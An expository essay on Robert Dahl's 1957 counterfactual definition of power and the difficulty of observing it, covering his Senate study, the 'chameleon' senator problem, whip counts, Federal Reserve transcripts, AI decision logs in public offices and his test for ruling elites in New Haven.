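# Robert Dahl's Behavioral Definition of Power and the Problem of Observing It

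## The definition and the observations it asks for

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the American political scientist Robert Dahl proposed a definition of power that researchers could work with. A party A has power over a party B "to the extent that he can get B to do something that B would ..." The political scientist David Baldwin remarks in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that discussions of power still commonly begin by citing Dahl's article.

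The last few words of the definition refer to a counterfactual. A researcher can observe what B does, but not what B would have done had A not acted. Dahl knew his definition would be hard to apply. He had failed to find the observations it needs for the United States Senate, and he closed the article by wondering whether they exist for any institution. Some public offices now use software that recommends a decision to an official and stores both the recommendation and what the official did with it. These records look much like the evidence Dahl was missing.

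### Two commands to drivers

Dahl explained his idea of power with two examples. In the first, a man on a street corner says to himself that he commands every driver on the street to keep to the right, and they all do. Dahl thought most people would regard the man as mentally ill if he insisted that he had the power to make them do it. In the second, a policeman stands in an intersection where most traffic ordinarily goes straight ahead. He orders the drivers to turn right or left, and they do, so it seems natural to say that he has power over them.

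In both scenes, the cars move as commanded, so a record of only the commands and the cars' movements would not distinguish the policeman from the man on the corner. The policeman has power over the drivers because most of them would have gone straight on without him, whereas they would have kept right without the man on the corner. Dahl did hold that power requires some connection between A and B, and the man speaks only to himself, but giving him a loudspeaker would not change the conclusion that he lacks power over the drivers.

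The word "most" matters because some drivers at the intersection presumably meant to turn left all along. They obeyed the policeman as promptly as the rest, but he had no power over them with respect to that turn, because they were already going to make it. An onlooker cannot tell them from the drivers the policeman diverted. So even in Dahl's clear case, judging that the policeman has power requires knowing how traffic usually moves there, which the scene itself does not show.

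Dahl saw that the difference between his two scenes is roughly the difference between mere association and cause, and that philosophers since David Hume had not settled what that difference is. He avoided the question of whether power is a kind of cause, but his definition still depends on a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, so most of the difficulty remains.

The word "get" has caused a smaller dispute. Steven Lukes, a later critic of Dahl, held that the 1957 concept was broad enough to include accidental influence. Baldwin replies that "get" already implies purpose: someone who asks a friend to get a congressman to back a smoking ban is asking for a deliberate act. This is a fair reading of ordinary English, but it fits less well with the rest of the article, where Dahl stated that his measure does not depend on A's intent. His example was a father who asks his son to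 stay home and mow the lawn, which unfailingly makes the boy go swimming instead. The father's effect is the opposite of what he wanted, but Dahl was prepared to count it as a curious negative kind of power. Lukes's broader reading therefore seems to fit the 1957 text better. The dispute matters for software because many people would hesitate to ascribe purposes to it.

### Base, means, scope and amount

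Dahl thought the statement "A has power over B" was nearly useless without more detail. He treated power as a relation among people. He called the parties actors, and an actor could be a single person, a group, an office, a government or a nation-state. He called the party whose behavior A is trying to change the respondent. He used "power," "influence" and "control" interchangeably because he was interested in the primitive notion behind all of them. He used the President of the United States and Congress to show what a fuller statement would contain.

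The base of the President's power is the resources he can exploit: patronage (the gift of public posts), the constitutional veto, his standing with the national electorate, and even his charm. The base is inert until he uses it, and the means are the ways he does so, such as promising a post or threatening a veto. The scope of his power is the range of responses he can affect in Congress, such as passing a bill, killing one or holding hearings. The amount of his power is expressed as a probability. In Dahl's example, the chances are nine in ten that the Senate will let a veto stand if the President promises a judgeship to five key senators.

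Dahl noted that much of the best writing on power examines its bases, as in a study of a nation's war potential. Such work can indicate who is likely to prevail, but it supports only inferences about power, because Dahl ultimately compares two actors by the responses they evoke. A statement of how much power an actor has must also specify the means and the scope. A President might influence the Senate easily on one kind of bill and hardly at all on another, and a single figure for his power would hide this difference.

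The article's formal measure of the amount of power, which Dahl labeled M, is the probability of the response with A's action minus its probability without that action. The subtraction is needed because the nine-in-ten probability alone doesn't show how much power the President has. If the Senate would have let the veto stand nine times in ten with no judgeships on offer, the promise made no difference and the President, like the man on the street corner, has shown no power.

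### Conduct that others can check

Dahl (1915–2014) worked in several federal agencies as a young man, led an infantry platoon in the Second World War and then taught at Yale for the rest of his career. In *Robert A. Dahl*, his colleague David Mayhew (2018) writes that Dahl took his questions from political theory and wanted to answer them with evidence, if possible by counting. Mayhew places him near the front of the "behavioral revolution" of the 1950s and 1960s, when younger American political scientists were dissatisfied with history, philosophy and description and wanted propositions they could test. The label was never exact, and in *The Behavioral Approach in Political Science* (1961) Dahl himself compared the approach to the Loch Ness monster because one could say with some confidence what it was not.

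David Truman (1951), in *The Implications of Political Behavior Research*, had given a plainer account after a summer seminar at the University of Chicago. The aim was to describe government through "the observed and observable behavior of men." Constitutions and statutes were evidence, but a researcher had to be able to trace any statement about them back to people's actions. Hypotheses should be precise, and the evidence orderly enough for later research to confirm or correct the findings. Truman wanted quantitative answers where possible but otherwise accepted qualitative ones. For a concept like power, this meant that a claim to have found it should rest on conduct that another researcher could check.

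Half of Dahl's definition meets this standard easily, because what B did is behavior. The other half, what B would otherwise have done, is not behavior because it never occurred, so no archive will contain a record of it. Truman had left some room for this half by admitting behavior that researchers could directly infer as well as behavior they observed. But the most obvious way to make the inference is by experiment, and he had little enthusiasm for that. He considered experimental and laboratory situations cut off from the full realities of politics, and thought students of politics could mostly leave them to the other behavioral sciences.

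Dahl dealt with the gap by separating two kinds of definition. His "formal" definition presupposes observations that may rarely be possible. An operational definition is the procedure a researcher follows with the data available. Dahl expected these procedures to differ from one study to the next, so political science would have a variety of limited theories of power well before it had a single one. The formal definition was still useful as a standard for identifying the defects of a working measure. This is a modest role for a definition, and probably the right one. Because the two kinds of definition are separate, a measure can be perfectly checkable, in Truman's sense, and still miss what Dahl meant by power.

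### Two observations, one course of events

The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, later stated the difficulty in general form and called it the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Take a unit *u*, which may be a person, a household or a plot of land, and suppose it could receive either a treatment *t* or a control *c*. Write Y_t(*u*) for the response the unit would give under the treatment and Y_c(*u*) for its response under the control. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference

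Y_t(*u*) − Y_c(*u*).

A unit receives either the treatment or the alternative, so an observer can see only one of the two outcomes. A fourth grader who spends the year on a new arithmetic program cannot spend it on the standard one. In Dahl's second scene, the unit is a driver arriving at the intersection, the treatment is the policeman's order, and the unobserved outcome is the way the driver would have gone without the order.

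Holland argues that we rely on an assumption even in cases that seem to escape the problem, such as flicking a switch and seeing the light come on. We conclude that the switch turned on the light because we assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. If the light had been going on and off by itself all evening, the same observation would prove very little.

He described two ways around the problem. A researcher can assume that the unit is stable and use its earlier behavior without the treatment in place of the missing term, as people do when they reason about light switches. Or the researcher can estimate an average effect, rather than the effect on a single unit, by comparing many units that received the treatment with many that did not. That estimate depends heavily on how each unit came to be in its group. Both methods rely on assumptions that the researcher usually cannot test.

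Dahl's example of the policeman is convincing because he stipulates that most traffic at the intersection ordinarily moves ahead. The reader can then use ordinary mornings to infer what drivers would have done this morning without the policeman. That inference is reasonable at an intersection. It is much less reasonable in a legislature, where one bill is seldom quite like the last and members may have changed their minds in between.

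Holland also insisted that an effect is always relative to some alternative, and Dahl's "otherwise" doesn't specify which one. Without the policeman's order, the intersection might be empty, or have a working traffic light, or have the policeman waving everybody on. How much power he has depends on which of these the researcher has in mind.

### A recommendation and a decision on record

A caseworker in a public office might use a computer system, in many offices an AI system, that recommends an action or conclusion for each case. She accepts the recommendation or decides differently. The system keeps a time-stamped record, called a decision log, of the recommendation and the decision that followed. A human decision that departs from the recorded recommendation is called an override.

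A simple version is in use at Britain's interior ministry. The Home Office's *IPIC Reporting and Offender Management (ROM) User Guide* (2023) describes a list of recommended immigration cases that staff can accept, reject or place on hold, with a count for each category. The tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, applies fixed rules and is not trained on data, so it is simpler than most of what people now call AI. According to the British information regulator's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), it recommends which case a caseworker should take up next, but not whether to grant or refuse an application. The ministry told the regulator that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. After accepting a recommendation, staff must still enter the action in another system for it to happen.

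Such records would have been useful to Dahl. He required that A's action come before B's response, and a decision log records that order. He also imagined how much one could deduce about who ran the Soviet Union from a full record of when each top leader revealed his position. But he confined power to relations among human beings, so strictly, A is the office that wrote the rules or bought the system, the recommendation is its means, and the caseworker is B. Others apply the definition to the advice itself. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a mathematical treatment of AI advice, takes Dahl's "otherwise" to mean the default course of events and his "extent" to mean how far the advice moves people off it.

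Researchers already draw conclusions from what caseworkers do with recommendations. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a comparison of six state and county systems, uses the documented frequency of rejections to judge whether human oversight is more than nominal. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a decision-support tool listed in a public register of algorithms with an assurance to citizens that caseworkers have the final say. The paper warns that caseworkers may feel compelled to accept output that looks neutral and objective. If caseworkers never override a tool, that could mean their right to do so is only nominal, or that they agree with its recommendations.

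A caseworker who accepts a recommendation may have been about to make the same decision anyway, like the driver who was already turning left, or the recommendation may have changed her mind. The log entry is the same either way. In the Home Office case, even the "otherwise" in Dahl's definition is uncertain, because without the tool the caseworker would have searched for her next case herself and might never have opened this file. It remains unsettled whether anything in a decision log, perhaps the overrides or the number of cases, can substitute for the decision she would have made without a recommendation.

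## The 1957 measure and its trial on the US Senate

Dahl's measure of power compares B's behavior when A acts with B's behavior when A does not. He and two colleagues tried it on the US Senate, but the Senate's published records showed neither behavior in the form he needed.

### From two probabilities to one number

In the simplest case, A either performs some act or does not, and B either makes some response or does not. Dahl wrote p1 for the probability that B responds when A acts, and p2 for the probability that B responds when A does not act. His measure M, named after the German word *Macht*, is then

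M = p1 − p2.

In one of Dahl's illustrations, the act is a nationwide television appeal by the President for higher taxes, and the response is a Senate vote to raise them. If the probability of that vote is 0.4 after an appeal and 0.1 without one, M is the difference, 0.3. Over a hundred such occasions, the appeals would add about thirty tax increases.

In his fuller example, Dahl wants a student called Jones to read *The Great Transformation* over the holidays. Left alone, Jones has about one chance in a hundred of reading it. If Dahl politely asks him to, the chance is still one in a hundred, so M is 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. If Dahl threatens to fail him in his course unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Only the means differs between the two cases, which is why Dahl wanted any figure for power to be stated together with the means used.

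Dahl made up both probabilities and assumed that nothing else relevant in Jones's surroundings changes between the two cases. If another professor had assigned the same book that week, some of the 0.98 would be due to her.

Dahl set three necessary conditions for power. The first is that A's action must come before B's response, an obvious condition that he thought critically important in practice. He imagined a company whose president announces new policies and whose top officials comply at once, but where the head of the sales department had proposed every one of the policies to the president beforehand. An investigator whose records began with the announcements would wrongly attribute the power to the president. Dahl thought that dated records of such proposals would also clear up some of the mystery around White House advisers such as Harry Hopkins and Sherman Adams.

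The second condition is a connection between A and B, or at least an opportunity for one. Dahl left "connection" undefined and valued the condition mainly because it lets a researcher rule out many possible relations early. The third condition is that A's action changes the probability of B's response. The polite request to Jones meets the first two conditions but not the third.

M ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 when A always gets B to do something B would never otherwise do, and 0 when p1 equals p2, meaning that B's response is statistically independent of A's action. M can be near 0 because Jones is indifferent to the threat, or because he already had a 95 percent chance of finishing the book. In the second case M cannot exceed 0.05, however frightening the threat. M therefore depends on B's prior inclination as well as on A's resources, so a low value does not prove that A is weak.

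Dahl called values below 0 negative power, as when a father's request to mow the lawn makes his son go swimming instead. He suggested that the Legion of Decency, a Catholic group that condemned films, sometimes had negative power over moviegoers, and he noted that people often credited Stalin with negative power over the US Congress's votes on foreign aid. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, pointed out that if A expects a spiteful reaction, he can still get what he wants by ordering the opposite.

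The sign of M also depends on which response the researcher chooses to count. If the response is the defeat of a bill, and bills fail more often when they are in the President's program, M is positive. Dahl accepted this result, although most people would describe the President's influence as negative.

### When two powers are comparable

Dahl was less interested in whether someone has power than in who has more of it, and a single number is not enough to compare two actors. In the responses alone, they can differ in scope, in the number of people they affect and in the change in probability, M.

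Dahl compared himself with the New Haven police. He could get each of ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon, with a probability close to one, when they would rather have left for New York or Northampton. The police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from staying past the legal limit. Dahl thought no one could say which of them had more power unless they were willing to treat the two relationships as comparable.

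Nothing in the idea of power justifies giving attendance at an examination the same weight as moving a car, or any other relative weight. Multiplying the number of possible responses by the probability of changing each one assumes equal weight. It gives about ten changed responses for ten students at a probability near one, and twenty for the police if they dealt with forty parked cars.

Differences in scope cause the same trouble when comparing two fathers. Dahl supposed that he could induce his son to bathe every evening and brush his teeth, while a neighbor could induce his own son to serve him breakfast in bed. Counting responses would put Dahl ahead by two to one, but few fathers would agree. Under a stricter rule, one scope is greater only if it contains everything in the other and at least one thing more, so neither father's scope is greater. The respondents have to be comparable too.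 Persuading 49 undergraduates to support federal aid to education is not the same as persuading 49 senators, who at the time made up a majority of the Senate.

If the scope and the respondents do match, the actor with the larger M has more power. Dahl supposed a 0.6 probability that two-thirds of the Democratic senators would back the President's education proposals. That figure would stay at about 0.6 whatever Dahl himself did for the proposals, but it might rise to 0.8 if Lyndon Johnson, the majority leader, put his full skill behind them. Johnson's M is therefore 0.2 and Dahl's is 0. This method can rank any number of actors, because if Johnson ranks above a second senator and that senator above a third, Johnson also ranks above the third.

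Dahl could not say in general what makes two cases comparable. He left the term undefined, for each researcher to settle according to the purpose of the study. For one study all Senate votes might count as comparable, and for another only votes on foreign policy that involve large sums of money. But he did think some choices were worse than others. He criticized a study of a large Southern city in which the researcher had asked leaders to pick, from a list of forty names, the ten they would want to decide on a project for the community. The answers suggested a pyramid with a few people at the top. Since the question did not distinguish taxes from schools or new industry, Dahl could not tell whether the same few led on everything or different people led on each issue.

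### Thirty-four senators

Dahl had studied the Senate with James March, to whom he said he owed a particularly heavy debt, and with Nasatir. They presented their results to the American Political Science Association in September 1956. They wanted to rank senators by their influence over the Senate's decisions, separately for foreign policy and for tax and economic policy. They included the 34 senators who had held office continuously from early 1946 to late 1954, long enough to provide a fair number of votes. They took the votes, and the sorting of votes into the two fields, from the *Congressional Quarterly Almanac*.

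A senator can do more than act or not act, because he can also act in the opposite direction. Dahl therefore allowed three kinds of conduct before a vote, each with its own probability that the Senate passes the measure:

| Before the vote, the senator | Probability that the Senate passes the measure |
|---|---|
| works for it | p1 |
| works against it | p2 |
| does nothing | p3 |

The symbol p2 has changed its meaning here. For Jones it was the probability without any action by A, and in the Senate that baseline is p3. A senator's power when he supports a measure is the amount by which he raises its chances above the baseline, and his power when he opposes one is the amount by which he lowers them:

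M1 = p1 − p3

M2 = p3 − p2.

Take a senator who can persuade some of his colleagues. Measures pass with a probability of 0.7 when he works for them, 0.5 when he does nothing and 0.4 when he works against them. His M1 is 0.2 and his M2 is 0.1. Dahl thought the most useful way to combine the two was to add them, and he called the sum M*:

M* = (p1 − p3) + (p3 − p2) = p1 − p2.

The persuader's M* is 0.3, which is also 0.7 − 0.4. The baseline cancels out, so a researcher can calculate M* without knowing how the Senate behaves when the senator does nothing.

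The simplification loses some information even in theory. A senator who can only block a measure (p1 = 0.5, p3 = 0.5, p2 = 0.2) and one who can only promote it (p1 = 0.8, p3 = 0.5, p2 = 0.5) both have an M* of 0.3. Dahl wrote that M* is 0 when the outcome stays the same whatever the senator does, but it can also be 0 when a senator's effects cancel out. If a senator is so divisive that any activity on his part, for or against a measure, brings out its supporters and raises its chances from 0.5 to 0.7, his M1 is 0.2 and his M2 is −0.2. His M* is then 0, even though he affects the Senate a good deal.

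These defects matter less than the reason the simplification was welcome. Nobody kept a systematic record of what senators did or what positions they took before a vote. Dahl judged that reconstructing one would be exceptionally difficult for a single session, let alone for eight years. The three researchers therefore took each senator's roll-call vote as a sign of what he had done beforehand. A roll call shows whether a senator voted for or against a measure, but not whether he had done nothing before the vote, so the data could not yield p3. M* does not require p3, but it therefore omits the comparison with doing nothing, which Dahl had just described as the essence of the formal concept.

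In the end the three did not rank the senators by M* itself. Senators had not all voted on exactly the same measures, which weakens any comparison of their separate scores, and the three also had a somewhat different idea of what an ideal measure should be like. They compared senators two at a time. The procedure is easier to follow with figures, which here are invented, for two senators whom Dahl used as an illustration, Walter George and William Knowland:

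| | George favors | George opposes |
|---|---|---|
| Knowland favors | Senate passes 90% | Senate passes 40% |
| Knowland opposes | Senate passes 70% | Senate passes 10% |

George's position makes a difference of 50 points when Knowland is in favor (90 − 40) and 60 when Knowland is opposed (70 − 10). Knowland's position makes a difference of 20 points when George is in favor (90 − 70) and 30 when George is opposed (40 − 10). George's effect is larger in both situations, so he ranks higher. If either comparison had gone the other way, the rule would not have ranked him above Knowland.

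In ordinary cases the test reduces to one inequality, because the cells in which the two men agree appear on both sides of each comparison and cancel. The test is then whether the Senate passes a larger share of the measures that George favors and Knowland opposes (70 percent) than of those that Knowland favors and George opposes (40 percent).

Comparing rates also avoids crediting a senator with influence just because he is often on the winning side. Suppose the Senate passes nine measures in ten regardless of either man's position, and George is the supporter in 100 of their disagreements and Knowland in only 10. George would be on the winning side in 91 of the 110 cases because he usually supports measures and measures usually pass. But the passage rate would be 90 percent whichever man was the supporter, so the method would correctly show no difference between them.

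Of the 561 possible pairs among the 34 senators, the researchers tabulated 158 (28 percent) for foreign policy and 206 (37 percent) for tax and economic policy. They used absolute values, so a senator whose support reliably made a bill fail would look as powerful as one whose support reliably made it pass. Dahl mentions that at least one senator did seem to have such negative power on some kinds of issues.

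The senators who ranked high on both taxes and foreign policy were George, Clyde Hoey and Burnet Maybank. Hugh Butler of Nebraska and William Langer ranked low on both. Many others ranked quite differently in the two fields. Harry Byrd and Eugene Millikin were in the top group on taxes and the bottom group on foreign policy. Warren Magnuson tied with Carl Hayden at the head of the foreign policy list and was in the bottom group on taxes. A single overall ranking would have placed men like these near the middle, which supports Dahl's insistence on specifying the scope.

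Dahl found the results roughly consistent with general knowledge, and nearly every seasoned observer believed that George was the most powerful man in the Senate. Some details are less reassuring. Neither Hayden nor Magnuson sat on the Foreign Relations Committee in those years, whereas J. William Fulbright, who sat on it for at least five of them, ranked in the middle group on foreign policy. Butler had at least five years on the Finance Committee and still ranked low on taxes. Committee seats may have mattered less than people supposed. The method may also have measured something other than influence, such as how often a senator's opinions happened to match the majority's.

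### The chameleon and the satellite

Dahl described a "chameleon" senator who takes no position on any bill beforehand, guesses how the majority will vote, and votes the same way. Suppose the Senate holds 100 votes, passes 60 measures and defeats 40, and the chameleon guesses right every time. Every measure he votes for passes and every measure he votes against fails, so p1 is 60/60 = 1 and p2 is 0/40 = 0. His M* is therefore 1, the highest score possible, even though he has had no influence on anyone and, if anything, the Senate has power over him.

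| Senator | p1 | p3 | p2 | M* | Influence on colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 1.0 | not observed | 0.0 | 1.0 | none |
| Persuader | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | some |

The persuader loses about a third of the contests in which he supports a proposal, and these losses lower his score on M*. Someone who takes on difficult causes will generally score lower than someone who waits to see who is winning.

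Finding the missing p3 would not expose the chameleon. Suppose he is away for another hundred votes, chosen at random, and 60 of those measures pass. His p3 is then 0.6, his M1 is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and his M2 is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, so he still looks influential. The mistake is treating his vote as a prior attempt to influence the Senate. Dahl's first condition requires A's action to precede B's response, and in a roll call the senator's vote is part of the response. March had already warned in *An Introduction to the Theory and Measurement of Influence* (1955) that if the premiers of Hungary and Romania behave alike, that is not enough to show that one influences the other.

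Dahl's remedy was to classify the chameleon's votes as doing nothing. M* excludes occasions when a senator does nothing, so the researcher would leave those votes out and calculate the score from the bills that the senator worked to pass or defeat. A pure chameleon would have no score, because no votes would remain.

The correction matters just as much for a senator who usually guesses the outcome and occasionally tries to persuade. Suppose he guesses correctly on 80 bills, of which 48 pass. On 20 others he tries to persuade, working for ten, of which six pass, and against ten, of which five pass. These 20 votes give an M* of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. When all 100 votes are pooled, p1 becomes 54/58, or 0.93, and p2 becomes 5/42, or 0.12, giving an M* of 0.81. An investigator with only the roll calls could calculate the pooled M* but not the M* for the 20 votes he tried to influence.

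Dahl used the term "satellite" for a chameleon who follows one particular colleague. He had no evidence that Hoey was one, but he asked readers to suppose that Hoey took no position of his own and always voted as George did. Hoey would then rank as high as George without influencing anyone. The example is uncomfortable because Hoey was one of only three men at the top of both lists.

Bovens and Beisbart (2008), in *Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters*, later worked out a case of this kind for a court of three judges who decide by majority. Each judge votes yes half the time. One is a leader, another copies the leader's vote 90 percent of the time, and the third votes independently. The court says yes with probability 0.95 when the leader votes yes and 0.05 when the leader votes no. The probabilities are the same for the follower's votes. M*, which amounts to the difference between the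 two probabilities, is therefore 0.90 for both judges.

Bovens and Beisbart instead ask what would happen if one judge switched his vote and nothing else changed except as a result of that switch. Suppose the leader has voted no. If he had voted yes, the follower would probably have done the same, and the chance of the court voting yes would have risen from 0.05 to 0.95. Now suppose the follower has voted no. The leader has probably voted no as well, and the follower's switch would not change the leader's vote. If the follower had voted yes, the court would have voted yes unless the leader and the independent judge had both voted no, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The follower's switch therefore raises the chance of a yes from 0.05 to 0.55, an effect of 0.50.

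| Judge | Plain difference | Effect of switching the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Follower | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Independent judge | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The follower still scores 0.50 because his own vote often decides the result in a court of three. In a Senate of 96 members, one vote rarely decides the result, so a satellite's score would be close to zero. Bovens and Beisbart could distinguish the two judges only because they had stipulated who copies whom. If the judges agreed equally often because they shared the same political views, their voting record would look the same, and each would score 0.50.

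### A theorist argues with an operationalist

Dahl put his conclusions into a short dialogue between a "conceptual" theoretician, who defends M, and a strict "operationalist," who thinks a concept is only the procedure used to measure it.

The operationalist distrusts the phrase "in principle." Perhaps one could in principle observe what senators do before they vote, he says, but the chance of doing so for a large number of decisions is negligible. Researchers will use whatever data they can get, and because their data differ, they will measure different things. In physics, different instruments for measuring mass are expected to agree, but he does not expect the same of measures of power. He would rather drop the word "power," or at least speak of Power 1, Power 2 and so on, each tied to its own procedure.

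The Senate study gives this position more support than the dialogue spells out. Scores from roll calls rank the chameleon above the persuader, but scores from actual attempts at persuasion would not rank the chameleon at all. If two procedures can disagree that badly, giving their results the same name can lead readers to apply conclusions about one to the other. Dahl's later practice also fit the operationalist's prediction. Baldwin counts six operational definitions of influence in *Who Governs?*, Dahl's 1961 book on New Haven.

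The theoretician concedes nearly all of this. But he denies that the observations M requires are impossible, because they would need only known techniques and break no law of nature. He also thinks that comparing a working measure with M can lead researchers to invent a better one.

Dahl's claim about possibility needs a qualification. Because of the problem Holland later described, known techniques could at best yield probabilities over many votes that researchers are willing to treat as comparable. Dahl had already admitted that this willingness rests on judgment.

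The theoretician's best argument, though, is the chameleon. Someone who defined Power 1 as the score calculated from the roll calls would have to report that the chameleon has the maximum amount of it, and would have no grounds for calling that result a mistake. Recognizing the mistake requires an idea of power that is independent of the procedure. The operationalist seems to be right about what researchers will end up doing, but he could not explain why anyone should be dissatisfied with it.

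### Records of positions before the vote

The Senate was relatively visible and had long kept good records, which gave force to the question Dahl asked just before the dialogue: if the necessary data did not exist for the Senate, for what institutions were they likely to exist?

When Dahl proposed his measure in 1957, some records of where legislators stood before a vote had already begun to accumulate in the House of Representatives. Party leaders there poll their own members in the days or hours before an important vote. These polls are called whip counts, after the whips, the party officers who gather votes. The political scientist C. Lawrence Evans recovered many of the counts from former leaders' papers. His archive, described in *Whip Counts* (Evans 2012), covers House Democrats from 1955 to 1986 and House Republicans from 1975 to 1980. It contains more than 650 counts and nearly 150,000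 positions of individual members, each recorded as yes, leaning yes, undecided, leaning no or no. On April 7, 1965, for example, Democratic leaders asked their members about the bill that created Medicare, and the House passed it the next day.

The leaders almost never made the counts public at the time, so Dahl could have made little use of them in 1957. But the counts contain what he lacked, which was members' dated positions from before the vote. With these files, a researcher can distinguish a member who was undecided until the last day and then joined the winning side from one who declared himself early, even though the roll call lists the same vote for both.

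Researchers can also use the whip counts to study the leaders' influence, taking a member's stated intention as a proxy for what he would have done without it. Burden and Frisby (2004), in *Preferences, Partisanship, and Whip Activity in the U.S. House of Representatives*, compared Democrats' stated intentions with their votes on 16 bills in the 92nd House (1971–1972). Two-thirds of the members who switched did so in the direction their leaders wanted.

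This is better evidence of influence than any roll call, but it is still not Dahl's measure, M. A third of the switches went against the leaders, so members evidently changed their minds for other reasons too, and some of those reasons may have contributed to the favorable switches. The switches could also understate influence, because they leave out members who gave way to the leaders before the count. Burden and Frisby argue that their method does understate the party's influence.

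The files also have gaps where Dahl would have needed them most. The Democratic counts for 1962 to 1970 come from the papers of Hale Boggs, which, according to Evans (2012) in *Archival Sources*, track members' positions until fairly late but are uneven on last-minute changes. For 1975 and 1976, Evans found mostly final tallies, which probably miss the earlier positions. There is no count for the Civil Rights Act of 1964, because the party was divided along sectional lines and the White House did the polling itself.

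Comparable evidence exists for the US Supreme Court, where justices vote in a private conference before the final decision. Some justices recorded these votes in docket books. According to *Inside the Taft Court*, a large body of research shows that justices commonly changed their votes between the two stages, and much of the Court's apparent consensus came from conference dissenters who joined the majority. In the final vote, such a justice appears on the winning side, like Dahl's satellite.

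The fullest records may be those of the Federal Open Market Committee, the body that sets US interest rates. In *The FOMC* (2005), Meade used transcripts from Alan Greenspan's years as Chair to compare members' formal votes with what they said in discussion. Members disagreed about the short-term interest rate around 30 percent of the time in discussion but officially dissented in 7.5 percent of votes, so most of the disagreement does not appear in the voting record.

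Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2023), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, used the transcripts of 268 Federal Open Market Committee meetings between 1966 and 1990 to record the interest rate that each participant preferred, which gave them 4,772 observations. They estimated that the committee's decision moves almost one for one with the Chair's preference, much less with anyone else's, and least with the preferences of participants who had no vote. They also found that members who formally dissented had less effect on decisions at later meetings.

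Dahl lacked a record like this, and it fits the common view that the Chair dominates. But a chameleon Chair, who sounded out his colleagues and then announced the rate they were ready to accept, would produce almost the same one-for-one relation. To rule that out, one would have to know what the members were prepared to accept before he began asking, and the transcripts start only when the meeting does. They also contain few cases of doing nothing, because each participant at a typical meeting states a preference in turn, so p3 is mostly missing even here.

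## Contested decisions as the test of who rules, 1958 to 1961

In the Senate study, Dahl had no record of how a bill would have fared without a given senator's efforts. A year after publishing it, in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), he proposed a test that works around this gap by using decisions on which people wanted different results. He was challenging the belief that a small group secretly runs a city or a country. He admitted that this belief has a strong appeal, partly because it makes whoever holds it look like an insider, but he objected that people can put it in a form that is almost impossible to disprove.

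If a city's elected officials do not look like a ruling elite, someone who believes the city has one can answer that the real rulers are behind the officials. If an investigator then identifies those people and they do not seem to rule either, the believer can place another group behind them, and so on without end.

Dahl had two sociologists in mind, Floyd Hunter and C. Wright Mills. Hunter's *Community Power Structure* (1953) described Atlanta as a city dominated by a small circle of mostly business leaders. Dahl had criticized this study of a Southern city in 1957 without naming it. Mills's *The Power Elite* (1956) made a similar claim about the whole United States, with corporate, political and military leaders at the top. Dahl thought it astounding that neither man had seriously tried to test his main hypothesis on a range of specific cases. The sociologist G. William Domhoff, who thinks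 Hunter and Mills were broadly right, objects in *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research* (2007) that Dahl turned a dispute about who holds power in America into a dispute about method.

### What a ruling elite would have to do

By a ruling elite Dahl meant a minority whose preferences regularly prevail when people disagree on key political issues. He held that one can strictly test for such an elite only under three conditions:

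1. The supposed elite is a well-defined group.
2. There is a fair sample of key political decisions in which its preferences run counter to those of any other likely group.
3. In those decisions, its preferences regularly prevail.

Under the first condition, an investigator must say who belongs to the elite before checking how often it wins. If those people lose, the investigator cannot then name different members or claim that the real leaders are hidden.

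The second condition is there because a group can get what it wants without having any effect. Suppose, in an invented example, that a city's bankers liked the outcome of 18 out of 20 important decisions. In 16 of the 20, nobody else wanted anything different, and the bankers won two of the other four. Their overall success rate of 90 percent makes them look dominant, but they won only 50 percent of the decisions in which they had opponents.

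A fair sample of disagreements in which the named group often lost would refute the hypothesis. Its defenders could still propose a different group, but they would have to name it and accept the same test. If the sample contains no disagreements, the hypothesis is untested rather than refuted.

Dahl also rejected three shortcuts. The first was to treat a group's potential for control as actual control. He accepted that New Haven's leading businessmen and the leaders of both parties could together get almost anything they agreed on, but they might seldom agree. The second was to infer a ruling elite from the fact that some people have more influence than others, which is true nearly everywhere. The third was to generalize from a single kind of decision, which ignores that a group's influence can vary from one kind of decision to another.

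The conditions are clearer than anything Dahl found in Hunter or Mills, but "key," "fair" and "regularly" leave much to judgment. Raymond Wolfinger, who was Dahl's research associate on the New Haven study, acknowledges part of the problem in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971). The political scientists Nelson Polsby and Andrew McFarland had drawn up criteria for choosing which issues to study, but neither gave a threshold for separating important issues from unimportant ones. Two investigators could accept Dahl's test, choose different issues in the same city and reach opposite results.

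### Three kinds of decision in New Haven

Dahl did his own study in New Haven, a city of about 160,000 people with two competitive parties and very unequal wealth. In *Who Governs?* (1961), he reports that the fifty largest property owners, fewer than one taxpayer in 1,600, held nearly a third of the assessed value of the city's real estate in 1957. He wanted to know who governs when everyone can vote but other resources are so unequal.

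Dahl considered five possible answers to the question of who rules. Wealthy "Economic Notables" might coordinate policy in private. An elected executive might hold together a broad coalition, or a group of chieftains might bargain on more equal terms. Each area of policy might instead have its own leaders, who kept out of one another's way, or these separate leaders might fight when their aims conflicted.

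The study covered decisions on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. Redevelopment was an obvious choice because New Haven did so much of it. Wolfinger reports that, on one measure of program size in 1966, the city had received about $790 per resident, compared with an average of about $54 for all cities. Redevelopment decisions included clearing Oak Street, a poor neighborhood beside the business district. School decisions included selling two old high schools to Yale.

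Dahl used six operational measures of influence in the book:

1. Changes over time in the social and economic background of people who held city office.
2. How far people in a particular social or economic category took part in local affairs.
3. Who succeeded in getting proposals adopted or blocked in a set of decisions.
4. The characteristics of samples of participants in each area.
5. The characteristics of registered voters who took part to different degrees and in different ways.
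6. Changes in how different social strata voted.

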